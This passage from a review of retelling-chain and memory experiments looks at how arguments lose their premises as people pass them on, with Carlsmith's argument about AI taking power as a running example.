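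According to the researchers, the strict instructions helped with the legend but not with "The War of the Ghosts" because people can only be more accurate about a story they have understood well enough to reproduce. This is plausible, and it would mean that asking for accuracy helps least with the arguments people find strangest. However, the follow-up tests compared the two stories with each other under each set of instructions. The legend did better under the strict instructions, and neither story did significantly better under the relaxed ones. A direct test would compare retellings of "The War of the Ghosts" under strict and relaxed instructions.

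Other designs give up some of this control to get closer to ordinary conversation. In an open diffusion study, researchers give a piece of information to one member of a real group and track how it spreads. Kempe and Mesoudi mention one in which children passed on gossip more readily than surprising facts. Derex and colleagues accept that a chain in which each person learns once, from one other person, is unrealistic, but argue that simple experiments, like simple models, are often the only way to isolate the effect of one variable.

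### From actions to goals

Tellers can also replace several statements with a single broader one. Alex Mesoudi and Andrew Whiten looked for this in *The Hierarchical Transformation of Event Knowledge in Human Cultural Transmission* (2004). They described three everyday events, including a visit to a restaurant, entirely as low-level actions and had participants pass the descriptions along retelling chains.

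The levels form a hierarchy. In a restaurant visit, "she opened the menu" and "she told the waiter what she wanted" are low-level actions, "she ordered" is the goal they both serve, and "she ate out" covers the whole event. Psychologists call knowledge of such a routine a script. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) asked people to describe familiar activities in detail and found that they largely agreed on the characters, props, actions and order of events. They also agreed on how to group the actions into scenes, so a researcher who places one statement above another in the hierarchy is not relying only on personal judgement.

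Mesoudi and Whiten expected participants to impose a hierarchical structure on the descriptions and to describe the events at higher and higher levels as the chain went on. In their later review, they wrote that the descriptions became increasingly abstract as people passed them along, a tendency they call hierarchical bias.

The experiment is informative because the originals contained only actions, so the participants must have supplied the goals. If the originals had also included goals, these might have come to dominate simply because people remembered them better. The participants were doing what Kintsch and van Dijk's construction rule describes, and each new teller could apply the rule again to the previous teller's summary. A chain can get from a page of actions to "she ate out" in a few such steps, far sooner than if people dropped the actions one at a time.

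Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001), in *Perceiving, Remembering, and Communicating Structure in Events*, found a similar hierarchy in the way people watch events. Their participants watched videos of routine activities and divided them into large units on one viewing and small units on another. They treated the small units as parts of the large ones without being told to, and did so more strongly when they described the activity as they watched. When people described an activity from memory, they mentioned fewer units, but their descriptions were otherwise much the same. The task had already fixed whether they should think in large or small units, which left them little room to move to a higher level, so this similarity is only weak evidence against an upward shift.

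It is hard to say how reliable the 2004 result is. When Mesoudi and Whiten reviewed the field four years later, the evidence they cited for hierarchical bias was their own experiment and Bartlett's informal observations, whereas for the drift towards gender stereotypes they cited separate studies by two other researchers. Mesoudi's 2005 doctoral thesis, *The transmission and evolution of human culture*, which Whiten supervised, also reports evidence for the bias. Judging by these works, the bias is one team's finding, and an independent replication would strengthen the evidence considerably. The method can produce negative results, which counts in its favour. In the thesis, Mesoudi tested three other proposed biases, concerning status, anthropomorphism and juvenile features, and found no support for any of them.

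Retold material doesn't always become more general and predictable. Mesoudi and Whiten's review also describes an experiment in which people passed on ideas that violated a few intuitive expectations more faithfully than ordinary or merely bizarre ideas. A ghost, for example, thinks like a person but walks through walls. In another experiment, information about other people's social relationships survived better than comparable non-social information. The reviewers suggest that such findings are compatible with hierarchical bias, because people must have an expectation before they can be struck by its violation.

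These findings raise the possibility that an argument's conclusion survives retelling because of its content rather than its place at the top of the argument's structure. "Machines will turn against us" describes a conflict and attributes intentions to objects. Either feature might make it easier to pass on than a premise about commercial incentives. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by writing arguments in which a dull conclusion follows from a striking premise. If the conclusion still outlasted the premise, its position would be the more likely cause.

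### Filling in the missing steps

A goal resembles a conclusion in that it can stand in for the several statements that lead to it, so a teller who is short of time or memory can keep just the goal. But a listener can fill in the missing steps of a routine event more easily than the missing premises of an argument. Someone who hears only "she ate at a restaurant" can supply the menu, the order and the bill, because everyone knows roughly the same script. Writers rely on this, and their accounts of routine events leave out so much that a reader who didn't know the script could hardly follow them.

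By contrast, someone who hears only that AI could permanently take power from humanity can't infer Carlsmith's premise that a dangerous system might look attractive enough to deploy. They might just as easily imagine a malicious programmer or a weapons accident, which would give them a different argument for a similar conclusion.

The statements in an argument are also connected differently from those in an account of an everyday event. Ordering is part of eating at a restaurant, so a person who reports the visit has in a sense already reported the order. A premise is a reason to believe a conclusion, not part of it. Listeners will usually take a friend's word about having eaten out, but they need reasons to believe a forecast about a technology that nobody has built yet.

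Common knowledge can also mislead. Suppose the diner found a mistake in the bill and left without paying. If a teller shortens this to "she ate at a restaurant", the next listener will assume that she paid. The script has replaced an unusual step with the usual one, and the listener can't tell from the shortened version that anything is missing. In an unfamiliar argument, the conclusion often depends on the unusual steps. Most people assume that a company would notice a dangerous product and withdraw it. Someone missing Carlsmith's premise 3 will probably fall back on that assumption and find the conclusion absurd.

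Reconstruction of this kind can keep a claim stable for a long time without anyone copying it accurately. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, explain the idea with the story of Cinderella, which no two narrators tell in the same words. On an account associated with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother persist because they are the features narrators are most likely to remember or recreate. Sperber calls such points of convergence cultural attractors. Acerbi and Mesoudi regard copying and reconstruction as two ends of a continuum, and think only evidence can settle where a given piece of culture lies on it.

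If "machines will turn against us" is an attractor, its survival at the end of a chain would be very weak evidence that the chain had preserved what it started with. Mesoudi and Whiten's design, which left the goals out of descriptions to see whether people would add them, suggests a test. An experimenter could give the first person in one chain Carlsmith's premises without the conclusion, and the first person in another chain premises on the same subject that lead to a less dramatic conclusion. If both chains ended with machines turning against us, the conclusion would come more from the people retelling the argument than from the argument itself.

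## Retelling experiments with arguments

Bartlett passed arguments as well as stories along his chains, and he concluded that retelling tended to reduce the arguments to "a bald expression of conventional opinion". By contrast, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) reported in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that a short logical proof was about as convincing after eight generations in a chain as at the start. They knew of no experiment except Bartlett's that had followed arguments along a chain. The two results are compatible, because the experiments used very different arguments and asked people to do different things with them.

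### What was left of Bartlett's arguments

According to Claidière and colleagues, the arguments in Bartlett's chapter on retelling in *Remembering* lost nearly all their content after a few retellings. It is less clear what the remaining sentence or two represented.

Suppose the first person in a chain reads an argument for removing the traffic lights at a junction: drivers slow down when they are unsure who has priority, and slower collisions injure fewer people, so the junction would be safer without lights. If the last person writes "The junction would be safer without lights", the conclusion has survived without its premises. If the last person writes "Traffic lights keep people safe", the conclusion has disappeared too, and an opinion the participants probably already held has replaced it. Both versions are short and give no reasons, so a researcher who measures only how much the text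 has shrunk will treat them as the same result.

Bartlett's phrase suggests that conventional opinion replaced the argument in at least some chains. But when an argument supports something most people already believe, its conclusion is the same as conventional opinion, so the final version can't show which one the retellers reproduced.

Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, point out that Bartlett's theory explains why material stays the same as well as why it changes, since people have no need to alter what already fits their expectations. On this theory, a conventional conclusion should survive retelling whether or not anyone remembers the premises, while an unconventional one should drift towards something more familiar. If that is right, whether a conclusion survives depends less on the strength of the argument for it than on what the listeners already thought.

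Ost and Costall also think that Bartlett sometimes overstated how unreliable memory is, perhaps because he still had a reputation to establish. He was more careful about his method. He was certain that his experimental conditions "very greatly favour abbreviation", and he said that writing out a story one has read is very different from telling it to listeners. But he also thought that people take more care than usual in an experiment, so ordinary conversation might change material even more. His experiments may therefore overstate or understate how much material changes in ordinary retelling, and his results can't show which effect is larger for arguments.

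### A puzzle with a short proof

Claidière and colleagues wanted to know how ideas that seem obviously wrong spread. In most retelling experiments, people change the material towards whatever is easiest to think about. In an earlier study of stories about bloodletting, for example, people better remembered versions in which the healer cuts the part of the body that hurts, and other versions drifted towards these. Yet most people now believe that the Earth goes round the Sun, although they can see the Sun move and can't feel the Earth moving. The researchers suspected that arguments help such beliefs spread, and tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer.

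In the main puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". Most people choose "cannot be determined", because nobody has told them whether Linda is married.

The right answer is "yes" whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is a married person looking at John, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul is a married person looking at her.

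The premises are linked as Carlsmith's are. Without the fact that John is unmarried, for instance, the first case fails and "cannot be determined" becomes the right answer. Unlike Carlsmith's premises, these are all certain, and the puzzle contains everything needed to check the proof.

The researchers also used a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 by itself. People who get puzzles like these wrong are usually very confident, so a change of mind is harder to dismiss as one guess replacing another.

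### Talking it over

Before running any chains, the researchers tested whether the right answers would spread through a room. They divided 226 first-year students at the University of Lyon into 12 groups of between 11 and 25. Everyone worked alone at first and wrote down an answer five times over about four minutes. In half of the groups, students could then talk to their neighbours to try to get the whole group to agree. In the other half, they could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak.

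In the groups that talked, the odds of a correct answer grew by a factor of about 2.5 every minute for both puzzles. In the silent groups, they grew by a factor of about 1.2 for the bat and ball and hardly changed for Paul and Linda. The right answer prevailed even where very few students had it at first, such as two of 14 in one group and three of 24 in another, and though many of the others had given their wrong answer the highest possible confidence rating.

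In one group, no student had the correct answer before or after the discussion, and nobody worked out the proof. Discussion can spread an argument that someone in the group already understands, and it may repair a damaged one, but it didn't supply the missing proof here.

The students recorded only their answers and how confident they were, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those who changed their answer could have given the proof themselves. Some must have been able to pass on something persuasive, since the answer spread from neighbour to neighbour and seeing it written down had very little effect. But a student could have changed their answer at the end because everybody around them agreed. The researchers would have needed to collect the students' reasons to distinguish understanding from agreement.

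### Eight generations of the same proof

For the chains, Claidière and colleagues recruited 423 people online. The first generation, 30 people, solved the Paul and Linda puzzle and wrote an argument for their answer. The researchers then picked four complete arguments for "yes" at random and started a chain with each. Everyone in the next generation answered the puzzle without help, read one of the four arguments, and then gave a final answer with an argument of their own. The researchers drew a new argument from each chain's responses, showed it to the next generation, and repeated this up to the eighth generation.

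The researchers measured the results in two ways. Influence effectiveness is the share of initially wrong people who switched to "yes" after reading the argument. Transmission effectiveness is the share who switched and also wrote a complete argument, covering both cases. Someone who switched but wrote only "it has to be yes" counts towards the first measure but not the second, so the difference between the two is the share of people who adopted the answer without showing they understood why it was right.

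Neither measure showed a statistically detectable change over the generations, and the fitted trend puts transmission effectiveness at about 40% throughout. This is limited evidence that effectiveness stayed constant, because each later generation had only about 56 people, or 14 in each chain, of whom about ten started with the wrong answer. The data are also compatible with a fall from about 42% in the second generation to about 25% in the eighth, or with a rise to about 58%, but they rule out anything like the collapse that Bartlett described.

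More importantly, the researchers chose what each generation would read. They passed on only complete arguments, and only those by people who had first given the tempting wrong answer. The next generation never saw half a proof or a defence of "cannot be determined". The chains therefore show that people who learned the proof from someone else can teach it as well as the person who taught them, but not that an argument survives when people pass on whatever they remember or believe.

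People who remain unconvinced by an argument have little reason to repeat it, so some selection would happen naturally. But the experiment's rule also excluded people who were convinced and then explained their reasoning badly. If the researchers had instead passed on whatever a randomly chosen, initially wrong participant wrote, each step would have had about a 40% chance of producing a complete argument. About two chains in a thousand would then have produced seven complete arguments in a row, unless people could restore what earlier participants had left out.

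### Rebuilding an incomplete proof

Participants often reworded the argument heavily. One person received a proof in a few clipped phrases and wrote a much longer one that explained who was looking at whom in each case. People who were merely recalling a text would be more likely to shorten it, so the researchers took this as a sign that participants had understood the proof and were rebuilding it in their own words.

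To test the idea, the researchers gave about half of 295 new participants a complete argument from the earlier chains and the rest an incomplete one, such as "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true". That sentence mentions neither case but contains the idea that makes the proof work. It is close to what Reyna would call a gist of the reason, and someone who has it knows where to look for the missing steps.

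Incomplete arguments convinced 22.2% of the people who had started with the wrong answer, compared with 49.6% for complete arguments, and transmission effectiveness fell from 32.8% to 15.4%. But of the 26 people whom an incomplete argument convinced, 18 (69%) went on to write a complete one, about the same as the 66% among people who had been given the whole proof.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 69%. First, the groups were small. The researchers calculated that they could reliably have detected only a difference about as large as that between 66% and 34%, so incomplete arguments might have left people with a noticeably poorer understanding without the experiment showing it. Second, the 26 converts may have been unusually good at puzzles. A one-line hint convinced fewer people than a full proof did, and those it convinced were probably the ones who could see how to complete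 it.

They probably wouldn't have found the proof just by thinking again. In another experiment, 59 people with the wrong answer learned only how 50 earlier participants had supposedly voted, either 45 to 5 for "yes" or 45 to 5 for "cannot be determined". None of them switched to "yes". When the researchers added an argument for each answer, 62% switched if the majority favoured "yes" and 47% if it favoured the other answer. With so few people, that difference was not statistically significant.

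These figures can be used to estimate how well the proof would survive retelling without the researchers' selection. Suppose a line of people all start with the wrong answer. Each person who is convinced tells the next whatever argument they would have written in the experiment, and the line ends when someone is unconvinced. The estimate assumes that any argument short of the full proof convinces people as often as the incomplete ones did. If the first person hears a complete argument, after three retellings about 5.4% of lines still have the complete proof, and another 2.7% have only the right answer or part of the reasoning. The remaining 92% have lost the answer as well.

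In this estimate, the conclusion barely outlasts the argument. Two-thirds of the people who still believe the conclusion can prove it, after both one retelling and three, because people repair incomplete arguments about as often as others damage complete ones. If people dropped steps at a constant rate and nobody restored them, the share would keep falling. The estimate probably overstates slightly how well the proof survives, since some people who are persuaded will give a wrong argument instead of an incomplete one, and wrong arguments persuade hardly anyone.

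### Taking the answer on trust

The researchers also tried telling people the answer. Of the 160 participants in this experiment, 107 started with the wrong answer. The experimenters told some of them that the correct answer was "yes" without giving a reason, and told the others the same thing with a complete argument. The table compares the results with those for arguments from another participant. The percentages in the middle column for the experimenters' answers were calculated from the published counts.

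| What people received | Adopted the answer | Adopted it and gave a complete argument | Complete arguments among those who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenters' answer, no argument | 39% | 12.5% | 7 of 22 |
| A participant's incomplete argument | 22.2% | 15.4% | 18 of 26 |
| A participant's complete argument | 49.6% | 32.8% | 39 of 59 |
| The experimenters' answer with a complete argument | 78% | 49% | 25 of 40 |

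The experimenters' word alone persuaded more people than a participant's incomplete argument did, but far fewer of the people it persuaded understood the answer. Of the 22 who accepted the answer on authority, 15 couldn't give a complete argument for it. They had little more than the conclusion, although they had read every premise of the proof moments earlier.

Adding the argument roughly quadrupled the share of people who accepted the answer and could prove it. The share who accepted it but couldn't prove it stayed about the same, at 27% without the argument and 29% with it. An authority who explains the reasons may therefore leave as many people with an unsupported belief as one who doesn't, while helping many more understand. This would be easy to miss in a survey that measured only agreement.

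The seven who could prove the answer produced the whole argument without having been given any part of it. Knowing that the answer was "yes" presumably helped, because they could stop defending "cannot be determined" and look for a reason it might be wrong. Or they may have worked out the proof first and accepted the answer because of it, while people who found no proof went on disbelieving the experimenters. Either way, being told only the conclusion was sometimes enough for people to recover the whole argument, at least in a puzzle with the premises on the page.

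None of the people who had accepted "yes" on the experimenters' authority cited that authority as a reason, so the next listener would have heard only a weak argument or none. To test how such a listener would respond, the researchers showed three of these people's incorrect arguments to 35 people who had the wrong answer. Only one ended up with the right answer and a correct justification. The researchers then gave another 28 people a second-hand appeal to authority, in which a participant supposedly said that the experimenters had told them the answer. Four changed their minds, but none of them could prove the answer, and one repeated the appeal.

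Here, the conclusion spread poorly without its argument, probably because "yes" seems plainly wrong to anyone who hasn't seen the proof. Each new listener is already confident of a different answer, and a stranger's unsupported assertion does little to change it. A conclusion spreads much more easily without its argument if listeners already half believe it or have no opinion about it. Bartlett's "conventional opinion" is the extreme case. We should therefore expect conclusions to outlast their premises mainly when people find them plausible without the premises. A surprising conclusion is more likely to disappear along with its argument or become less surprising as it is retold.

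### How far a good argument would spread

In real life, people hear about a subject from more than one person, and some work out the answer for themselves. Claidière and colleagues built a simple population model to see what difference this makes. In each generation, 1,000 new people try to solve a puzzle, and 10% of them find the correct argument alone. Everyone else hears one or more arguments from randomly chosen members of the previous generation. If at least one argument is correct, the listener adopts it with a probability equal to its transmission effectiveness. People who have the right answer never give it up.

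A formula that fits this description, though it is a reconstruction and not the researchers' own, is

*p*′ = 0.1 + 0.9*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]

where *p* is the share of the previous generation with a correct argument, *p*′ is the share in the next, *t* is transmission effectiveness and *N* is the number of arguments each person hears. The term (1 − *p*)ᴺ is the chance that all *N* of them are bad, so the expression in square brackets is the chance of hearing at least one good one.

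In the paper's example, with *N* = 1 and *t* = 0.9, all 1,000 people in the first generation have the correct argument. In the next generation, 100 people find it alone and 810 of the other 900 learn it from somebody else, for a total of 910. The formula also gives 910, then 837 for the following generation. The decline slows and stops where *p*′ equals *p*, which for *N* = 1 is at 0.1 / (1 − 0.9*t*). The share settles near 53% when *t* = 0.9 and near 18% when *t* = 0.5, which is not much above the 10% who find the argument alone.

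Hearing several arguments makes a large difference. The researchers focused on a transmission effectiveness of 50%, which they describe as relatively modest. But this is higher than the 32.8% they measured for complete arguments that came from another participant, so the table shows the formula's results for both.

| Arguments each person hears | Final share with a correct argument, *t* = 0.5 | Final share, *t* = 0.328 |
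|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 21% |
| 3 | 49% | 29% |
| 4 | 53% | 34% |
| 5 | 54% | 36% |
| No limit | 55% | 40% |

The formula matches most of the researchers' reported simulation results. In both, a single argument has to be about 90% effective before more than half the population ends up with it, and with *t* = 0.5 the benefit of extra arguments levels off after about four. The results differ slightly when people hear three arguments: the researchers report a final share above 50%, whereas the formula gives 49%.

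At the measured effectiveness, even unlimited exposure leaves most people without the argument, partly because in the model a second good argument has no effect on anyone whom the first failed to convince. In a discussion, a listener who doesn't follow one explanation can ask for another, which helps explain why transmission was nearly 100% effective in some groups of Lyon students. If it were 100% effective, then by the formula everyone would eventually have the argument, even if each person heard only one.

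The model depends heavily on the 10% who find the argument for themselves. They replace what is lost in each generation, so the correct argument can never die out. That assumption is reasonable for a puzzle that contains its own solution, but few people who hear that AI might take power from humanity will come up with Carlsmith's six premises on their own. If nobody does, the formula becomes *p*′ = *t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]. When people hear one argument each, the share with a correct one is then multiplied by *t* every generation, shrinking until none are left.

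When people hear several arguments each, a good argument survives only if *N*, the number they hear, times *t*, its transmission effectiveness, is greater than 1. If *p*, the share of people who have the good argument, is small, the chance of hearing it at least once is about *Np*, so the next generation's share is about *Nt* times the last one's. An argument with a transmission effectiveness of 32.8% slowly disappears if people hear three arguments each, because 3 × 0.328 is just under 1. If they hear four, it persists, and about 18% of people end up with it. A little more exposure or a slightly clearer explanation can decide whether an argument survives.

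Written originals change this picture considerably. Carlsmith's report remains available however badly people retell it, and anyone who consults it has the same role as the people in the model who discover the argument independently. Even a few such readers would keep the complete argument in circulation, though most people might not hear it from them.

### When people retell the puzzle as well

Everyone in the chains of Claidière and colleagues read the original puzzle before seeing anyone else's argument. Each participant therefore learned the premises directly from the puzzle (that Paul was married, that John was not, and who was looking at whom), and only the reasoning had to be passed on by retelling. In ordinary conversation, people usually learn the facts and the reasoning from the same speaker.

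In *Social Filtering of Reasoning Problems*, a master's dissertation at the Portuguese university ISPA, Mascarenhas (2017) studied what happens when people have to pass on the facts of a problem as well. Participants answered three reasoning problems and wrote each one down from memory as accurately as they could. The next generation then solved the problems as the previous one had written them, and the process continued for three generations. Errors built up from one generation to the next, which led people to give more wrong answers.

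One of the dissertation's examples, a variant of the bat-and-ball problem, shows how a small omission can change the answer. A TV and a DVD cost 110 cents together, and the TV costs 100 cents more than the DVD, so the DVD costs 5 cents. If someone retells the problem without "more than the DVD", the TV costs 100 cents and the DVD costs 10. The next person will answer 10, which is correct for the version they received.

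A person who receives half of the Linda proof can see that something is missing, because the conclusion doesn't yet follow. The shortened TV problem still makes sense, so even an excellent reasoner has no reason to suspect that a phrase was lost, and understanding the problem doesn't help them restore it. The lost phrase also made the problem difficult, because without it the tempting answer is correct. Bartlett's participants similarly made unfamiliar stories more conventional when they retold them.

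Mascarenhas expected this kind of loss because earlier studies had found that people who give the tempting answer pay less attention to the crucial part of the problem. They may never have taken in the words "more than the DVD", and so answered the easier problem from the start. In her own data, people who remembered a problem more accurately also reasoned better about it. Better memory could have improved their reasoning, but using a phrase to solve a problem could also have helped them remember it. The growth in errors along the chains is harder to explain that second way, because later participants never saw the original wording.

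The same thing can happen to a premise in an argument about AI. Carlsmith's premise 3 is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive enough to deploy. A hurried speaker could shorten this to "it is hard to build safe AI", which sounds like the same point but drops the comparison that explains why anyone would release a dangerous system. A listener might sensibly reply to the shortened version that companies will wait until they have solved the problem, but that is a poor answer to the premise Carlsmith wrote.

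### Why the proof lasted and Bartlett's arguments didn't

Claidière and colleagues suggest that Bartlett's arguments fared worse because they were fairly long, his participants had no reason to care about them, and he asked people to memorise them rather than use them to convince someone. All three explanations are plausible, but the two experiments differed in all of these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

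The purpose of the task may well have mattered a great deal. A person reproducing a text can write down whichever sentences come to mind, but a person trying to persuade someone needs the sentences to make sense together and is more likely to notice when they don't. The students in the previous section also changed what they passed on according to what they thought the task required, leaving out more of a story when they imagined telling it to a friend. An experimenter could test this directly by giving the same argument to two sets of chains, asking one to recall it and the other to convince the next reader.

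The researchers also scored success differently. Bartlett compared the words and ideas in each version with the original. Claidière and colleagues tested whether each version still persuaded people, and whether those people could complete the proof. An argument can score well on their measure even if every sentence in it has changed. It is the better measure of whether listeners can evaluate and defend a conclusion, but it doesn't show whether numbers, dates and qualifications have survived.

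Their chains provide little evidence about forgetting over time, because participants read and wrote the arguments in a single session. The researchers suspect that the proof makes "yes" feel obvious only for a while, and that the wrong answer then becomes tempting again. People probably have to work out the reason again whenever they want to convince themselves or anyone else. If so, someone who has understood the proof once may not be able to give it a month later, though they may need only a small reminder.

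The largest obstacle to applying the result to AI is that a logical proof is unusually easy to rebuild. There is essentially one way to complete it, and people can tell when they have succeeded. Mathematicians have the same advantage because they can check each step of a proof themselves. Claidière and colleagues mention that mathematicians quickly accepted Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, even though the theorem contradicted beliefs on which eminent colleagues had staked their careers.

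Some of Carlsmith's premises would be nearly as easy to restore. Anyone can think of commercial and military reasons for building these systems, which is enough to recover premise 2. Premise 6, that losing power would be an existential catastrophe, will seem obvious to many people once they have accepted premise 5. But premise 3 depends on evidence about how developers train AI systems and how well they can test them, and a listener who lacks that evidence can't recover the premise by thinking harder. At best, they can see that the argument needs some reason why careful developers would release a dangerous system.

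Even someone who reconstructed all six premises could not recover their probabilities from the premises alone. The other five premises don't imply that the third has a 40% chance of being true, and the person might think all six nearly certain. If they gave each premise a 95% chance, the product would be about 74%, whereas Carlsmith got 5%. They could answer many objections to the argument and still be badly wrong about how likely Carlsmith thought the catastrophe was.

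The incomplete-argument experiment's method would suit this question well. Researchers could remove one of the six premises, ask readers whether they accept the conclusion and why, and see who supplies the missing premise. If readers restored the incentives in premise 2 much more often than the technical difficulty in premise 3, people retelling the argument would be least able to recover the parts that most need expert evidence.

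## Experiments on opinions whose reasons have been forgotten

People can forget the argument that convinced them of an opinion within a month and still hold the opinion, without ever retelling it. Retelling chains are a poor way to study this because participants usually write down their versions soon after reading. Political scientists and psychologists have instead studied individuals, either by contacting them again days or weeks later or by withdrawing the evidence for a belief to see whether the belief disappears too.

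### Voters who forgot the issues

*The Responsive Voter* (Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau, 1995) reports an experiment with 356 adults on Long Island, New York. In the spring of 1991, they read a one-page fact sheet about two invented candidates for Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, with seven policy positions and nine personal details for each. They had already rated the policies without any candidate's name attached, so the researchers knew how much each person liked what each candidate proposed. Between 1 and 31 days later, interviewers reached 211 of them by telephone and asked them to rate each candidate, then to recall anything good or bad about him.

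About 54% of participants could not recall any issue that either candidate had addressed. Each position had a main statement, such as support for a crackdown on crime, and some details, such as mandatory sentences for drug kingpins. Close to 80% could not recall any details. Half of the original participants had answered at least 50 extra questions about the candidates straight after reading, which made them think harder about the policies. They still recalled only about one of the 14 main statements on average, compared with 0.74 for the others.

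Their ratings still reflected what they had read. The researchers put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and controlled for party loyalty. Going from the least to the most favourable view of the Democrat's policies raised his rating by 0.38, whereas the same change in what people remembered about him raised it by 0.15. For the Republican, the figures were 0.30 and 0.06. Neither effect of recall was significant at the 5% level. The details also seem to have affected ratings, because leaving them out of the analysis made its predictions of the Democrat's ratings significantly worse. Qualifications that most people could no longer state had apparently shaped their opinions.

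Watts and McGuire (1964) followed people for six weeks after a persuasive message and found that how well they recalled its arguments had no systematic effect on whether their change of opinion lasted. According to Lodge and colleagues, most replications found the same. *An Impression-Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation* (1989), an earlier paper from their group, also reported that people did not base their ratings on the particular facts they could remember, though the delay in that experiment was only minutes.

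However, people's views of the policies correlated only modestly with their ratings, at 0.28 for the Democrat and 0.38 for the Republican. Those views therefore accounted for about 8% and 14% of the variation in ratings.

Free recall by telephone is also a demanding test. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, an experiment on fact-checking articles, readers who wrote down everything they could remember produced only about 16% of an article's ideas. They answered 67% of multiple-choice questions about its details correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing. If they guessed when they didn't know, they knew about half the answers. Some of the Long Island voters may likewise have been able to recognise policies they could not name.

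People forget arguments about as quickly as they forget the policies and personal details in the fact sheet. In *Prior knowledge in recalling arguments in bioethical dilemmas*, students read a 1,455-word text with seven arguments for prenatal diagnosis and nine against. They recalled an average of 2.5 of the 16 arguments a week later and 1.7 after 12 weeks. No student recalled more than six either time.

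### Keeping a running verdict

Lodge and colleagues explain their results with their "on-line model", in which people judge each piece of information as good or bad when they receive it, update their overall impression, and store the new impression. They can then forget the information. If later asked for their opinion, they retrieve the impression, but if asked for reasons, they search their memory for something that supports it and may come up with reasons that had no part in forming it.

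This mechanism differs from forgetting a text. Carlsmith's premises and conclusion are both in his report, even if a reader forgets the premises sooner. A running verdict is formed by the reader and was never in the message. The fact sheet did not recommend either candidate, and two people who read it could form opposite opinions. By the time people forget their reasons, those reasons have also already shaped the opinion, so forgetting them need not weaken it.

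Nobody can observe the tally, so the researchers used the stability of people's ratings as indirect evidence for it. Most people who had rated the candidates on the first day still knew weeks later which one they liked, although recall of the issues had mostly gone within a week. But these people had already written down their verdict and may have remembered what they wrote.

The two mechanisms may also be more alike than they seem. Sheaffer, Goldsmith and Pansky (2018) propose treating an overall judgement, such as how likely a suspect is to be guilty, as a kind of gist memory, separate from memory for the details of the event. On this view, a verdict can persist in the same way as the gist of a story. The running tally is distinct in that people form the verdict as the information arrives, rather than working it out from memory when asked.

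A running tally works well for judging candidates, whose policies are largely independent reasons for liking them, but badly for linked premises. If a listener added one unit of worry for each alarming statement, Carlsmith's six premises would produce twice as much worry as his three-premise version, although both lead to an estimate of about 5%. Hearing that a premise has a 40% chance of being true might also add to the worry, but in Carlsmith's calculation that premise cuts the estimate by more than half.

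Removing a premise is harder still. If research showed that premise 3 was false, a listener who remembered only the running verdict would not know how much of their worry came from that premise. They might become slightly less worried, or not change their mind at all if they didn't realize the research was relevant.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People have trouble dropping a belief even when they remember the evidence and know that it was invented. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports two experiments. In the first, Stanford students read case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with their answers to a questionnaire about taking risks. For some students the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and for others he preferred cautious ones. The students wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers then told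 most of them that the evidence was fictitious, that other students had received the opposite pattern, and that nobody running the experiment knew the truth.

The 70 students in this experiment included a control group who never saw the pattern. Among the rest, learning that the evidence was fictitious weakened the belief only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation had made a difference. Afterwards, students predicted what percentage of successful and unsuccessful firefighters' answers to new questions would be risky. The table shows the prediction for successful firefighters minus the prediction for unsuccessful ones, so a positive number means that the student associated risk-taking with success.

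| What happened before the predictions | Evidence favoured risk | Evidence favoured caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody told them the evidence was fictitious | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| They explained the pattern, then learned it was fictitious | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| They learned it was fictitious without having explained it | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

On this measure, about 84% of the original gap remained among the students who had written an explanation and 45% among those who hadn't. A student who had explained that good firefighters brave danger to save lives still found that explanation plausible after learning that the two firefighters didn't exist. One student was so convinced that they warned the researchers "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

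The size of the difference is uncertain, because each group had only ten students and one of the three measures of belief showed no significant effect of explaining. The experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation but never learned that the evidence was fictitious, so writing one may have made students more confident in the belief initially as well as less willing to give it up.

When Anderson and colleagues questioned their students afterwards, all of them could describe the correction accurately and none doubted it, so disbelief doesn't seem to explain the result. Disbelief was common in a later experiment about a minibus accident, where over 40% of the people who remembered a correction did not think it was true.

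Several experiments have found the basic effect. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) told students that they had done well or badly at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the scores had nothing to do with their answers. The students' opinions of their own ability still reflected the false scores. The two papers share two authors, as do most of the other demonstrations they cite, so the experiments provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests.

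The firefighter students lost their evidence but kept a reason they had supplied themselves, and they could have defended the belief fluently. This complicates the finding that people who understand a proof can rebuild its missing steps. In the Linda puzzle, anyone who found a complete argument had found a correct one, but the firefighter students found explanations for opposite patterns, at most one of which could be right. A person who gives a good-sounding reason for a conclusion may therefore have recovered the original argument or invented another.

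People can even give reasons for a view they don't hold. In research on choice blindness, experimenters secretly reversed the wording of moral statements that participants had already rated, so that people who had agreed with a statement now appeared to agree with its opposite. Many didn't notice and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the position they had rejected.

Inventing new reasons may also make people forget the original ones faster. Soares and Storm (2017) had people study arguments on several issues and then try to think of new arguments on some of them. They were later less likely to recall the arguments they had studied on those issues, whether the new arguments agreed or disagreed with the studied ones. Someone who often argues in their own words that AI is dangerous could therefore find it harder to remember the argument that first persuaded them.

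### Remembering the claim itself

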